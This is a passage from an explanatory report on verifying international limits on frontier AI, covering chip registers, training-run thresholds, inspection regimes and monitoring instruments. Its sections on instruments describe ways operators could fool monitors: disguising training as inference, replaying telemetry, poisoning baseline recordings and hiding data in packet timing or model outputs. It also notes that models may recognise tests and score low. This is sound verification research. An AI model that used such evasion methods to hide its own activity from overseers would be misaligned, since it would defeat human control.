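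Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, AI far better than humans at all mental tasks. A year later the institute published a full treaty text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). It would give states 120 days to bring every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would spare nearly all hobbyists. States would update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

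An owner of 160 H100s could get around such a limit by spreading them across 11 buildings, with no more than 15 in each. The MIRI draft therefore treats chips that work together over a network as one cluster, wherever they are, and forbids owners from splitting up their chips to avoid monitoring.

Inspectors still have to find the chips. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate a data centre with about 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of verification and enforcement methods, warns that its own figure of 10,000 rests on a single analysis and that active concealment needs more study. Under the draft's assumptions about chip speed, a hidden site with 1,000 H100s would need about 12 days to complete the largest training run the draft normally permits, and a site with 10,000 would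 need 28 hours.

For most companies, counting chips would reveal little that isn't already known, since the largest data centres are conspicuous and their size is often public. Armed forces are more sensitive about revealing where their chips are, so the MIRI draft offers them a form of managed access, in which sensitive sites would have more automated monitoring and fewer visits by foreign inspectors. The draft acknowledges that this unequal treatment might look unfair.

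Some checks could begin without a treaty, because the United States already restricts exports of AI chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines methods that could be ready in about a year for checking where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. The US export agency, exporters or accredited private auditors could do the checking. Baker and colleagues add that if governments could verify how buyers used the chips, they might not need to ban sales to whole countries, and chip companies could earn more. That would give at least the sellers a commercial reason to support inspection.

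### Large training runs

Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that the chips perform. The MIRI draft bans most runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval for those above 10²². Training DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft would therefore stop frontier developers from training better models, though they could continue to sell access to existing ones. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, left chemical companies' ordinary business legal.

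A developer would have to show an international technical body all its code and data before a training run that needed approval. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, after checking that it used only methods on an approved list. The inspectors could not take data away, but the technical body could ask for copies of the model during and after training.

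Reading training code is far more intrusive than anything in the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). An expert who reads the code learns the method immediately, and the company would then depend on that person to keep it secret. The inspection team would also deliberately include people from the main rival country, whereas the CWC bars the accusing state's citizens from a challenge inspection team.

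Baker and colleagues propose a regime that would protect more of a developer's secrets. It could allow large training runs if, for example, the developer tested the model for dangerous abilities before releasing it widely. Machines would check whether the developer had trained the model as declared and whether all the chips in known data centres were accounted for. The two groups disagree about which runs are dangerous at least as much as about how to inspect them. Baker and colleagues' regime would cover only uses of thousands of chips for several months. Even 2,000 H100s running for two months would perform about 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the MIRI limit, so the regime could miss a run that MIRI would ban.

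Both approaches need some form of compute accounting, which is similar to comparing inputs and outputs at a chemical plant. A site with 10,000 chips has 240,000 chip-hours a day, and inspectors would check how many of them the declared work accounts for. If the chips were H100s and 5 per cent of the chip-hours remained unexplained, that would be enough for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 23 days, but a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than six years. With a higher limit, inspectors could therefore accept much rougher accounts, which require less of the company's data.

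A limit on training should also apply to the total across successive rounds on the same model. Otherwise a developer could stop just short of the limit and then continue under a new name. The industry experts of 2004 counted a site's accumulated cells for a similar reason.

### How efficiency erodes a threshold

A given amount of compute produces a better model every year, whereas a tonne of a nerve agent ingredient still makes about the same amount of nerve agent as it did in 1997. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. The table applies that rate to a model that initially takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The last column shows how long 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, would need to train it.

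| Years after the limit is set | Compute for the same ability (FLOP) | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days |

After a little over four years, a developer could train such a model with less than 10²² FLOP and would not even have to report it. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, reduced the compute needed by an estimated factor of 7.2 on its own.

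The technical body could respond by lowering the limits. Under the draft, its head could lower them immediately for 30 days in an emergency, after which the United States and China would both have to agree to the change. But each reduction would bring more companies under the rules, and a firm buying chips for an exempt cluster could not know whether the cluster would still be exempt two years later. After three years at the estimated rate, an equivalent limit on unmonitored clusters would be less than one H100. Scher and colleagues do not want governments to monitor home computers, which is one reason they would also restrict research.

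### Finished models

Inspecting a finished model means testing what it can do. A rule might require developers to measure how much a model would help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. Scher and Thiergart identify three difficulties: making sure inspectors test the right model, protecting both sides' secrets, and finding tests that work.

Inspectors of AI development also have to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that knew them could train the model to pass. The developer's main secret is the model weights, which are as easy to copy as a drug company's production organisms. But an inspector can test a model without taking a copy of it, and in this respect AI is easier to inspect than biology.

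A model's score on a capability test is hard to interpret. Harack and colleagues observe that a developer can prove that a model has an ability by demonstrating it, but needs much more evidence to prove that it lacks one. Models are also getting better at recognising tests, as Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, so a low score may not reflect how they behave in ordinary use. An unexpectedly high score would be more informative, since it could prompt inspectors to ask how the developer achieved it.

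A developer could also show inspectors one model and run another elsewhere. Nobody can confirm that a company has deleted every copy of a model, whereas inspectors can watch a government destroy its chemical weapons. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and published the weights of many of them. The MIRI draft allows people to keep using these models and restricts only substantial further training.

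### Who would inspect

*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the United Nations' scientific advisers, accepts that developers can report on their own systems but concludes that self-reporting does not replace external checks. The main proposals differ on who should carry out those checks.

The newest proposal is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which Shih, Song and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, published through the Safe AI Forum on 24 November 2026. They want to turn broad goals into specific, checkable claims, and they discuss three complementary approaches, which are oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. These correspond roughly to the people, evidence and hardware on which the other proposals also rely. Shih and colleagues say that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research and testing, as well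 as discussions with public authorities and industry.

| Proposal | What it would check | Who would check |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Location of chips, size of training runs, results of model tests | International inspectors, with more help from devices later |
| Scher and colleagues | Chips, training runs and research | American and Chinese inspectors and an international technical body |
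| Baker and colleagues | Uses of thousands of chips for months | Largely machines, with interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies |
| Harack and colleagues | Several kinds of agreement, including rules on work in data centres | Left open |
| Shih and colleagues | Specific claims about shared safety commitments | A combination still to be worked out |

Harack and colleagues distinguish direct verification, in which another state or an international body inspects the work itself, from indirect verification, in which that state or body checks the national regulator. Civil aviation and shipping use indirect verification. A company would probably prefer the indirect kind, because the people reading its files would work for its own government, as FDA inspectors do. A foreign government would find the result less convincing, especially if it suspected the regulator of helping the company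 cheat.

Scher and colleagues model their challenge inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but they reverse its voting rule. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it, whereas their council would need consensus to start one. The council would initially have only two members, the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection on its own territory. Each would still have its own intelligence agencies, as well as inspectors at the other's declared sites. But challenge inspections matter most for hidden sites, where a violator could use its veto to avoid inspection.

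The draft gives a state 24 hours to grant access after the council calls for an inspection, compared with up to five days for an undeclared site under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Inspectors could also search people leaving the site, which the convention forbids. Such searches make sense because a valuable model can fit on a storage device in someone's pocket, but a violator could still delete a lot of evidence before the inspectors got in.

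### Where the older treaties stop helping

The chemical treaty spreads its industry inspections over companies in dozens of countries. Only a few companies build frontier models, so inspectors could visit each one much more often, and random selection would offer little protection. Keeping reports confidential would also be harder. An inspectorate could announce that it had questions about 20 of 1,000 unnamed chemical plants without revealing which ones, but if it had questions about one of five AI developers, journalists would soon find out which one.

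An inspectorate would also have trouble finding independent experts. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff. Many of the people who can judge a frontier training method would therefore have worked for one of the inspected companies or might soon join one. Banning them from working for competitors would rule out most of the jobs they are qualified for.

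One advantage of having so few companies is that a government could consult every frontier developer in the country before drafting any rules, whereas the Chemical Manufacturers Association represented only a small share of the businesses that the Chemical Weapons Convention affected.

Governments are also likely to treat AI as a strategic asset. Harack and colleagues suggest that states could tolerate weak verification of biological weapons partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. If AI proves decisive in military competition, each state will want much stronger evidence of its rivals' compliance and be less willing to provide such evidence itself. An essay in War on the Rocks, an online security magazine, argues that two rivals might both want advance notice of large training runs, but only if neither expects a small lead to become a lasting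 monopoly.

A government might therefore forbid a company from opening a data centre to inspectors even if the company is willing, much as the US Departments of Defense and Energy opposed intrusive visits in the 1990s. The government's interest could also help the company, because officials who regard model weights as a national secret have reason to protect them from foreign inspectors. *How to Catch a GPU* leaves these legal, commercial and sovereignty problems out of its technical analysis and acknowledges that they may become the constraint before any technical limit does.

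### Can anyone inspect research?

The Biological Weapons Convention does not restrict research. An AI agreement could also leave research unrestricted if it only required tests before release, or if it was meant to last only a year or two. A compute cap meant to last decades would have to restrict research on algorithms too, because better algorithms would make the cap useless.

Scher lists 28 mechanisms for verifying a ban on research, ranging from whistleblower rewards to monitoring software on researchers' computers. Some are preventive measures rather than checks. The main difficulty is that the experiments are small. A study Scher cites found that developers had produced about half of the innovations behind DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 with less computing power than eight H100s. Eight H100s would cost about $250,000 at 2025 prices, and they make up a cluster half the size of the smallest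 one MIRI would monitor. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster in the world.

The counterargument is that small experiments often prove little. Developers report that many ideas that work on small models fail on large ones, and some of the most important innovations show their full value only at scale. Someone who wanted to use a new method in a frontier model would eventually need many more chips, which inspectors could find more easily. Scher therefore recommends that inspectors review the code of large training runs for methods that nobody has declared or published. A laboratory might develop an idea in secret, but it would risk discovery when it used the idea on monitored chips.

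In 2004, industry experts reached a similar compromise for biology when they told inspectors to look for scale-up instead of laboratory work. Looking for scale also seems the most practical way to limit AI research, since inspectors would focus on a few large runs and leave most experiments alone. But this approach fails if the violator also has a large secret data centre, and it becomes less effective as efficiency improves and runs get smaller.

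Inspectors could also interview researchers. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview staff at an inspected plant, and the MIRI draft would extend this to people who had left the field or worked in neighbouring ones. Interviewing each of 5,000 researchers for half a day a year would take 2,500 working days, which about a dozen full-time interviewers could manage. The larger problem for the company is that an honest answer to "what are you working on?" may itself be a trade secret. Harack and colleagues are more doubtful than Scher, and think monitoring the relevant people is probably infeasible.

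A ban might discourage most research even if inspectors caught few violators, because companies generally obey the law and investors would avoid illegal projects. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. If progress slowed in proportion to effort, which nobody has shown, a fall to 10 per cent would mean that efficiency gains took about 42 years, rather than four, to erode the MIRI limit. The ban would then be useful even though inspectors could not verify it completely.

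### When AI systems do the research

That estimate depends on research needing people, who can be deterred, interviewed or persuaded to inform on their employer. AI systems are taking over more of this work. According to IFP, a US think tank, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies said in a July 2026 letter that the companies are close to fully automating AI research. If research were fully automated, a secret project would need chips and a capable model but hardly any researchers, so there would be fewer potential whistleblowers.

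Monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. Inspectors could require software that scans a model's instructions and answers for banned research. Companies already scan for other prohibited uses, so Scher expects adding AI research to the scans to be fairly easy. Proving to an outsider that the software covers everything would be much harder, because running a model takes relatively few chips. The scans would also cover customers' conversations, which companies have promised to keep private.

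Another option is to prevent companies from building models that can do the research. Scher mentions a possible rule that would limit computer code to 5 per cent of a model's training data. This would hurt companies commercially, because writing software is one of their customers' main uses for these models.

### What research inspections would cost a company

Scher considers automated review the best way to monitor research at declared companies. An AI system would read a company's code, experiment logs and documents, and report only possible violations to inspectors. In principle, the company's methods would stay private, but each false alarm might lead a human inspector to look at the code.

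Suppose a developer makes 10,000 code changes a day and the system wrongly flags one in 1,000, producing ten false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year. The hypothetical firm with one secret could accept a yearly leak risk of about one in 300, so each alarm would have to carry a leak risk below about one in a million. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a company could not let an outsider investigate every alarm. It would be safer for the company's own staff to answer queries first, and for inspectors to see the code only when the explanation was inadequate. A dishonest company could abuse this arrangement, but inspectors could check its recorded answers against other evidence.

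Other measures expose less company information but provide weaker evidence of compliance. Scher suggests that at least five employees from different divisions could periodically sign a statement that no banned research was under way. This would be cheap and reveal almost nothing about the company's work, but it would not stop a competent violator. Full-time auditors inside the company would provide better evidence. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, but they work for the US government, whereas the MIRI draft would send auditors from both the United States and China.

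A ban on research would also make companies' secrets less valuable. If no company could lawfully use a new training method, a competitor would gain less by stealing it, so a firm might be willing to reveal more than it would today. But the method would regain its value if the agreement collapsed, and a foreign government preparing to break the agreement would want it even sooner. Companies would therefore still have reason not to show their unused ideas to a rival state's inspectors, even if they expected everyone to obey the ban for several years.

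## Instruments that answer one question and disclose little else

An instrument for selective disclosure reports only "compliant" or "not compliant" and withholds the data behind the answer. A developer that refuses to show its code to a rival state's inspectors might let such an instrument examine it. Chemical inspectors have used a partial version at commercial plants since 2006, and nuclear researchers have built prototypes for inspecting warheads. Most of the working examples for AI date from 2025 and 2026.

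### Chemicals, warheads and microbes

The OPCW's main instrument is a gas chromatograph joined to a mass spectrometer. The chromatograph separates a sample into its compounds, and the spectrometer records the masses of each compound's fragments. Software then searches a database for the resulting pattern. According to the OPCW's laboratory, the OPCW database covers about 5,000 chemicals on the treaty's schedules. In "open" mode, inspectors can also search general commercial libraries. In "blinded" or "restricted" mode, they can search only the OPCW database, so the software identifies treaty chemicals but not a company's other ingredients.

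OPCW's *Report on Schedule 2 Sampling and Analysis Start-up Period* (2008) covers the first 13 industrial inspections with this equipment, in 13 countries. Only two used blinded mode, although hosts could insist on it. The OPCW, which had argued for open mode, concluded that most host governments no longer thought open mode would expose a site's secrets. Sampling raised the typical team from three inspectors to five and added about €15,000 to the cost of a visit.

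Blinded mode also has a drawback for the company, because a general library may show that a compound is harmless when the treaty database leaves its identity in doubt. In several inspections, the instrument found traces of chemicals listed in the treaty database that were normal impurities from the plant's process. The OPCW's procedure could detect a chemical but not measure how much there was, so inspectors needed to know about the process to explain the traces. A company can therefore have to disclose more after a yes-or-no result than after a fuller measurement.

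An instrument of this kind also cannot identify chemicals missing from its database. At one plant, the database had no entries for three of the four declared Schedule 2 chemicals. A search limited to scheduled chemicals would have missed the frog toxin epibatidine, which is not a scheduled chemical.

Nuclear inspectors have a harder problem, because the radiation from a warhead can reveal its design. An information barrier is a sealed unit that measures the radiation, analyzes it internally and shows only a green or red light. Some check for general attributes, such as a minimum mass of weapons-grade plutonium. Others compare the object with a template, a warhead that both sides already accept as genuine. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, draws a parallel with AI and notes that the hard part is showing that the template is authentic. If the host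 supplied a fake template, every similar fake would pass.

Both sides also have to trust the unit. The host worries that it might secretly store the measurements, while the inspector worries that the host has rigged the light. They can design it together, build several copies and let the inspector choose at random which one to use and which to take apart.

Biological samples are harder to protect because the strain can be the trade secret. A sealed device could in principle test for the DNA of listed pathogens, report only whether it found a match, and destroy the sample. But harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones, so the firm would often have to explain a match, which might require disclosing details of the strain.

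### The main methods for AI

To compare the AI methods, suppose an agreement lets a data centre run existing models for customers (inference) but forbids it to train new ones.

| Method | What the verifier receives | Whom or what the company has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | A signed fingerprint of the software on a chip | The chip's security |
| Bandwidth limit | Confirmation that the limit is in place | Inspectors who check the cables |
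| Traffic recording | Fingerprints of the data entering and leaving | The recording device |
| Electrical sensor | A trace of the current, or only an alarm | Whoever holds the trace |
| Recomputation | A match or mismatch for each sampled piece | The place where the rerun happens |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Proof that a stated calculation took place | The mathematics and the software |

### Signed statements from chips

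Attestation relies on a protected area of a chip, known as a trusted execution environment, which is meant to keep out even the chip's operator. The manufacturer stores a secret key in the chip. When the chip loads a program, it computes a hash, a short string of characters that identifies the program. Any change to the program would change the hash, and nobody can reconstruct the program from the hash. The chip uses the key to sign the hash together with a random number that the verifier has just sent, so that the company cannot reuse an old statement. The verifier then checks the signature and compares the hash with a list of approved programs.

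The verifier learns which chip signed and whether its program is on the list, but sees neither the code nor the model weights. Somebody has to examine a program before it goes on the list, or the verifier couldn't rely on its hash. A company could limit that examination to a small supervising program that allows inference and blocks training.

Attestation could also help with testing finished models. Scher and Thiergart suggest using it to show that a developer has deployed the model that inspectors tested. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes related work in which protected hardware certifies a model's scores for performance, fairness and safety.

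Protected areas are already common in phones and cloud services, but frontier AI is harder to cover. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers Nvidia's system for its H100 chips the most relevant, because the protected area is on the AI chip itself. It judges such systems better suited to checking a single chip than a whole frontier training run. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that Google sells protected virtual machines but does not offer protected inference through the interface for its Gemini models. Anthropic and OpenAI did not document any protected inference.

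Existing products also address a different threat. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the trend has been to keep these systems fast even when that makes them less resistant to physical attack. That is reasonable for a cloud customer who trusts the data center's operator. Under an AI agreement, however, the operator is the one under suspicion, and if it extracted a chip's key, it could sign any statement it liked.

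### Limiting or recording network traffic

Training a large model on many chips requires moving huge amounts of data between them, while a model answering questions sends out mostly text. Scher and Thiergart propose to use this difference by limiting bandwidth. For example, 128 chips could communicate quickly with each other but have only a slow link to the outside. Inspectors would need to examine the cables and equipment but not the code.

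If each of the 128 chips produces 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, at four bytes each, the group has to send out about one megabyte a second. If the group secretly joined a larger training run for a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes per weight, sending one full update at that rate would take about 23 days, and a training run needs thousands of updates.

In practice the margin is smaller. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, note that chat services add about 200 bytes of packaging to each token. A link with enough bandwidth for this packaging could carry the update in under 11 hours. Training methods that need less communication would reduce the margin further. The 128 chips could also train a smaller model on their own. If they were H100s running at full speed, they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP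 in about three months.

Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway that records traffic instead of restricting it. All data entering or leaving the data centre passes through the gateway, which sends the verifier only hashes of the contents, while the company keeps the data. Later the verifier picks some hashes, and the company has to send the matching data to a secure facility, which checks whether the declared work produced it. If the company altered the data in the meantime, the hash would no longer match.

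Neither side has to trust a processor supplied by the other. A passive splitter on the optical fibre to the verifier gives the company a copy of everything the verifier receives, so the company can confirm that it consists only of hashes. A dishonest operator could hide messages in the technical labels on data packets or in the packets' timing, so the gateway overwrites unneeded labels and releases packets on a fixed schedule. Both sides contribute to any random numbers the gateway uses, so neither can choose them.

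The model's answers could still carry hidden messages. Rerunning a model often gives slightly different text, so a checker has to tolerate small differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this tolerance leaves room for about 0.1 bits of hidden data per token. In the worst case, where the operator controls every answer from 200,000 chips, this would be enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Software that reproduced answers exactly would close most of this gap.

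The gateway cannot detect secret training as long as the results stay in the building. As of June 2026, nobody had built one, though its inventors expected a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

### Measuring electricity

A sensor on a chip's power supply can show what kind of work the chip is doing without access to its software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models it had not encountered. Training stands out mainly because updating the weights gives the chip's current a distinctive pattern.

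They then disguised training as inference in four ways and tested the software on each disguise after training it on the other three. It detected at least 99 per cent of three of them. The fourth mixed small updates to a few added weights with ordinary inference, and the software detected only 48 to 88 per cent of it. An additional rule raised that to at least 98 per cent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent compared with ordinary training of the whole model.

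The chip's own counters provide similar information without a probe. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used them to separate training from other work. But the operator controls the software that reports the readings and could, as Gargiulo and Kulp point out, replay old ones while doing something else.

Kimpson tested a monitor that needs no examples of cheating. He recorded the current during permitted work on an H200 and had the software flag anything that looked different. On a test day, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of training that alternated with inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

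If every chip had that false alarm rate, a site with 10,000 monitored chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. The rate is unreliable because it is based on a single alarm. A verifier could also wait until many chips showed the same pattern before acting, since large training runs use many at once. Even so, a company would want much longer tests before agreeing to investigate every alarm. An alarm also shows only that the work is unfamiliar. The monitor was in alarm almost continuously during undeclared non-AI work, so a company would have to declare even a harmless new program before introducing it.

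The company could corrupt the recordings of permitted work, a weakness they share with warhead templates. In one test, Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold. The monitor then completely missed the form of hidden training that most resembled permitted work, and it gave no sign of a problem. Inspectors would have to be present when the company made the recordings and later test the monitor with training as hard to detect as a real violation.

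Electrical recordings can also expose a company's secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that recovered a model's structure and weights from physical signals. The verifier should therefore receive only the alarm, with the recording locked inside the device, as in an information barrier. A slower sensor might also help, because a coarser recording presumably reveals less, though Gargiulo and Kulp did not test this. Their software performed nearly as well when they kept only one measurement in 256.

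Electricity is a poorer guide to how much computing took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate the most hidden work that a perfect power meter could miss. In slightly changed notation, the energy limit is

H = [(r₂ − r₁)D + E] / s

D is the amount of declared work. Each unit uses between r₁ and r₂ of energy, depending on the numbers in the calculation, the chip's settings and other things the meter cannot detect. E is the uncertainty about cooling and other overheads, and s is the least energy a unit of hidden work can use.

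Suppose a company declares 1,000 units of work, which could plausibly need between 0.8 and 1 joule each. It uses only 800 joules, but the verifier has to allow for 1,000. If hidden work needs 0.5 joules a unit, the company can use the remaining 200 joules to do 400 hidden units, even if the verifier knows the overheads exactly. The hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

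In measurements on Nvidia's A100 chips, the upper bound on hidden work was 116 per cent of what the machine could do in the declared number format. The bound can exceed 100 per cent because hidden work may use a faster format. One schedule designed to evade the meter hid at least 41 per cent. The bound fell to 5.9 per cent under the tightest restrictions, which included letting the verifier rerun the declared work under observed conditions.

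If the same result held for H100s, 5.9 per cent of the chips at a 10,000-chip site could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 20 days, but would need more than five years for one of 10²⁶ FLOP. Power meters could therefore help to enforce a high limit on training compute, but would do little to enforce a low one.

### Recomputing random pieces of the work

Rerunning part of the declared work tests the company's account more directly. The company divides its record of the work into segments and gives the verifier a hash of each, a cryptographic commitment that fixes the record without revealing it. The verifier then chooses segments at random, and a trusted computer reruns them and compares the results with the record.

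If a fraction p of the segments is false and the verifier samples n of them, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a company misreports a fraction p of its segments, it escapes detection only when all n sampled segments are accurate, which has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1 per cent and n = 300, the chance of catching it is about 95 per cent.

| False segments | Chance with 300 samples | Chance with 3,000 samples |
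|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 3% | 26% |

The formula doesn't include the size of the workload, so checking a large run takes relatively little compute. Suppose a company divides a run of 10²⁶ FLOP into 100,000 equal segments. Rerunning 300 of them would repeat 0.3 per cent of the work, which 100 H100s at full speed could do in about 35 days. If 1 per cent of the segments were false, they would account for 10²⁴ FLOP, the level above which the MIRI draft bans most training.

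The formula assumes that the company cannot predict the sample or change its record afterwards, and that every segment is equally likely to be chosen. It also treats the draws as independent, which is close enough when the sample is a small part of the record.

This also assumes that a rerun always exposes a false segment. If it did so only half the time, the chance of catching the company in the first example would fall from 95 to 78 per cent. Honest segments must also pass every time. If one in 1,000 failed because of a technical fault, an honest company would have a 26 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in 300 samples. Reducing that chance to 1 per cent would require a failure rate of about one in 30,000.

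Sampling tests only the work a company has declared. If a tenth of its chips did undeclared work, every sample could still pass. A verifier would have to combine recomputation with compute accounting, and could use network records or power measurements to look for the undeclared work.

Even when a company is honest, a verifier who reruns its AI model will often get different outputs, because chips round numbers and adding them in a different order changes the rounding. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) cite a test in *DiFR* in which one model gave 80 different outputs to the same input over 1,000 attempts. Their team, which included a researcher at Anthropic, developed a way to check inference despite this noise. The company and the verifier use the same random seed, the number that fixes the software's random choices between possible tokens. More than 98 per cent of tokens then match,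 and the verifier measures how far the others depart from what it expected.

With 300 tokens of output, the method could distinguish a model almost perfectly from a cheaper, compressed version. It adds no work for the provider, and checking a finished text is often three to five times faster than generating it. A slight change in the setting that controls randomness was harder to detect when the provider and verifier used different types of chip. The verifier needs the model weights, so a company that keeps its weights secret would accept the check only if it ran somewhere the company trusted.

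Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, apply random reruns to training. At each update, their software records fingerprints of the data and of the model before and after the change. Each entry depends on the previous one, so removing or replacing an entry breaks the chain. The software occasionally reruns an update to check that the update followed the declared method.

The largest model Liu and Sharma tested had about 2 billion weights. Their system made training take at most 19 per cent longer and use at most 11 per cent more memory. If costs rose in proportion to time, a developer spending $100 million on a run could pay up to $19 million more, far more than any chemical company in the GAO's study spent on an inspection. Liu and Sharma designed the system to make published research easier to trust. Their fast version relies on the trainer being unable to tamper with a disguised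 program on its own computer, a weak defence against an intelligence service.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes recomputing blocks of training or inference inside protected hardware so that a customer can check a proprietary service. Several machines can check different blocks at once, which would save time, but the result would still depend on the security of the chips.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

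Zero-knowledge proofs, which researchers have studied for warheads, can also show that a company did a calculation as stated, without revealing its data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) outlines such a proof for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. The company commits to its data and starting model, and draws batches in a way the verifier can check. It then proves that each update followed the agreed method and combines these proofs into a single short one. The verifier does not have to rerun the training, and the company can keep even its choice of batches private.

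Computing time is the main obstacle. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needed 986 seconds to prepare commitments and 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 41 days.

Liu and Sharma cite a faster system for training, which needs up to a second per update for a model with 10 million weights. If the time grew in proportion to size, a model with a trillion weights would need up to 28 hours per update. These proofs are therefore currently impractical for frontier training, but they could be useful for small calculations, such as proving that the entries in a compute record add up to less than the limit.

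*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) aims to reduce the computation required. The company commits to its weights and to the intermediate results of a calculation, and the verifier then tests selected parts. The design treats the model's architecture (how its parts connect) as public. That would suit a company that has already published its architecture, but a frontier developer may consider it secret.

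Even a valid proof may not account for all of a company's chips. Kimpson and colleagues note that a "hollow" model can pass some proofs of inference using little compute. The company could then use the spare chips for something else.

### A data centre that both sides trust

Since frontier models are too large for practical zero-knowledge proofs, most sensitive checks would need a computer that can read the secrets but not pass them on. Baker and colleagues list small, mutually secured clusters among the equipment still to be built. Both sides would inspect the building and hardware and agree on the checking program. The company would send encrypted data for the sampled segments, and the cluster would rerun those segments and release only the result. The operators would then wipe its memory.

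Limiting the output protects well against bulk theft. If each of 300 checks returns only yes or no, a malicious program inside the centre could send out at most 300 bits through those answers. A one-terabyte file of model weights contains 8 trillion bits. But 300 bits are enough for a short secret, such as a release date or an important training setting, so the company would still need to examine the checking program.

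A larger danger is that somebody might break into the centre. To rerun a piece of training, the centre needs the code, the data and the weights from the start of that piece. A shared centre would therefore hold the most valuable secrets of several competitors, and one break-in could expose them all. A small trusted cluster at each company's own site would limit the damage, but inspectors would have to guard more buildings.

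*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes the first pilots, which are small. Amodo is building a system that combines network taps with Karvonen and colleagues' method on a rack of H200 chips. It sells its expertise in this field, and it also hosted the H200 equipment for both Kimpson's experiments and Gargiulo and Kulp's. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the instruments. That team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes, so the project provides better evidence than a supplier's demonstration.

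### What the instruments cannot do

An instrument at a declared site cannot find an undeclared data centre. This matters most to states, which would have to look for hidden sites by other means. A company would have less reason to worry, unless it expected a competitor to gain an advantage from a hidden site.

A state fears that its rival has altered a chip or sensor to report false results, while a company fears that the same equipment contains a hidden way to copy its weights. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey which concluded that no single method of checking how a chip was designed and made would give enough assurance against a highly capable attacker. Some alterations are too small to find easily, and a software update cannot remove them.

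States also have reason to distrust attestations from another country's chips. If China relied on chips designed in the United States, it would have to trust that nobody had kept a copy of the keys or built in an exception for American companies. The United States would have the same doubts about Chinese chips. Sensors and fibre splitters outside the chip avoid some of this problem because each side can supply and check its own equipment, but they provide less detail about the work, and someone still has to guard them against tampering.

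Companies have more to fear from metadata, the information about an activity that is still visible after an instrument hides the content. The number of hashes from a gateway could show how much traffic a developer handles, and a new electrical pattern could show that it is preparing a product. Daley's warning about combining harmless-looking records applies here too. To reveal less, instruments could send fewer reports, at fixed times and of a fixed size, but a violation might then go unnoticed for longer.

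Neither experiment with current probes measured how much a hostile verifier could learn about the company. Their detection rates help a state decide whether to rely on the instruments, but the hypothetical firm with one secret cannot use them to judge whether its yearly risk of a leak would be below one in 300. To find out, testers would have to give skilled attackers everything a verifier would receive over several months and see which secrets they could recover.

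## What AI companies have offered, accepted and resisted

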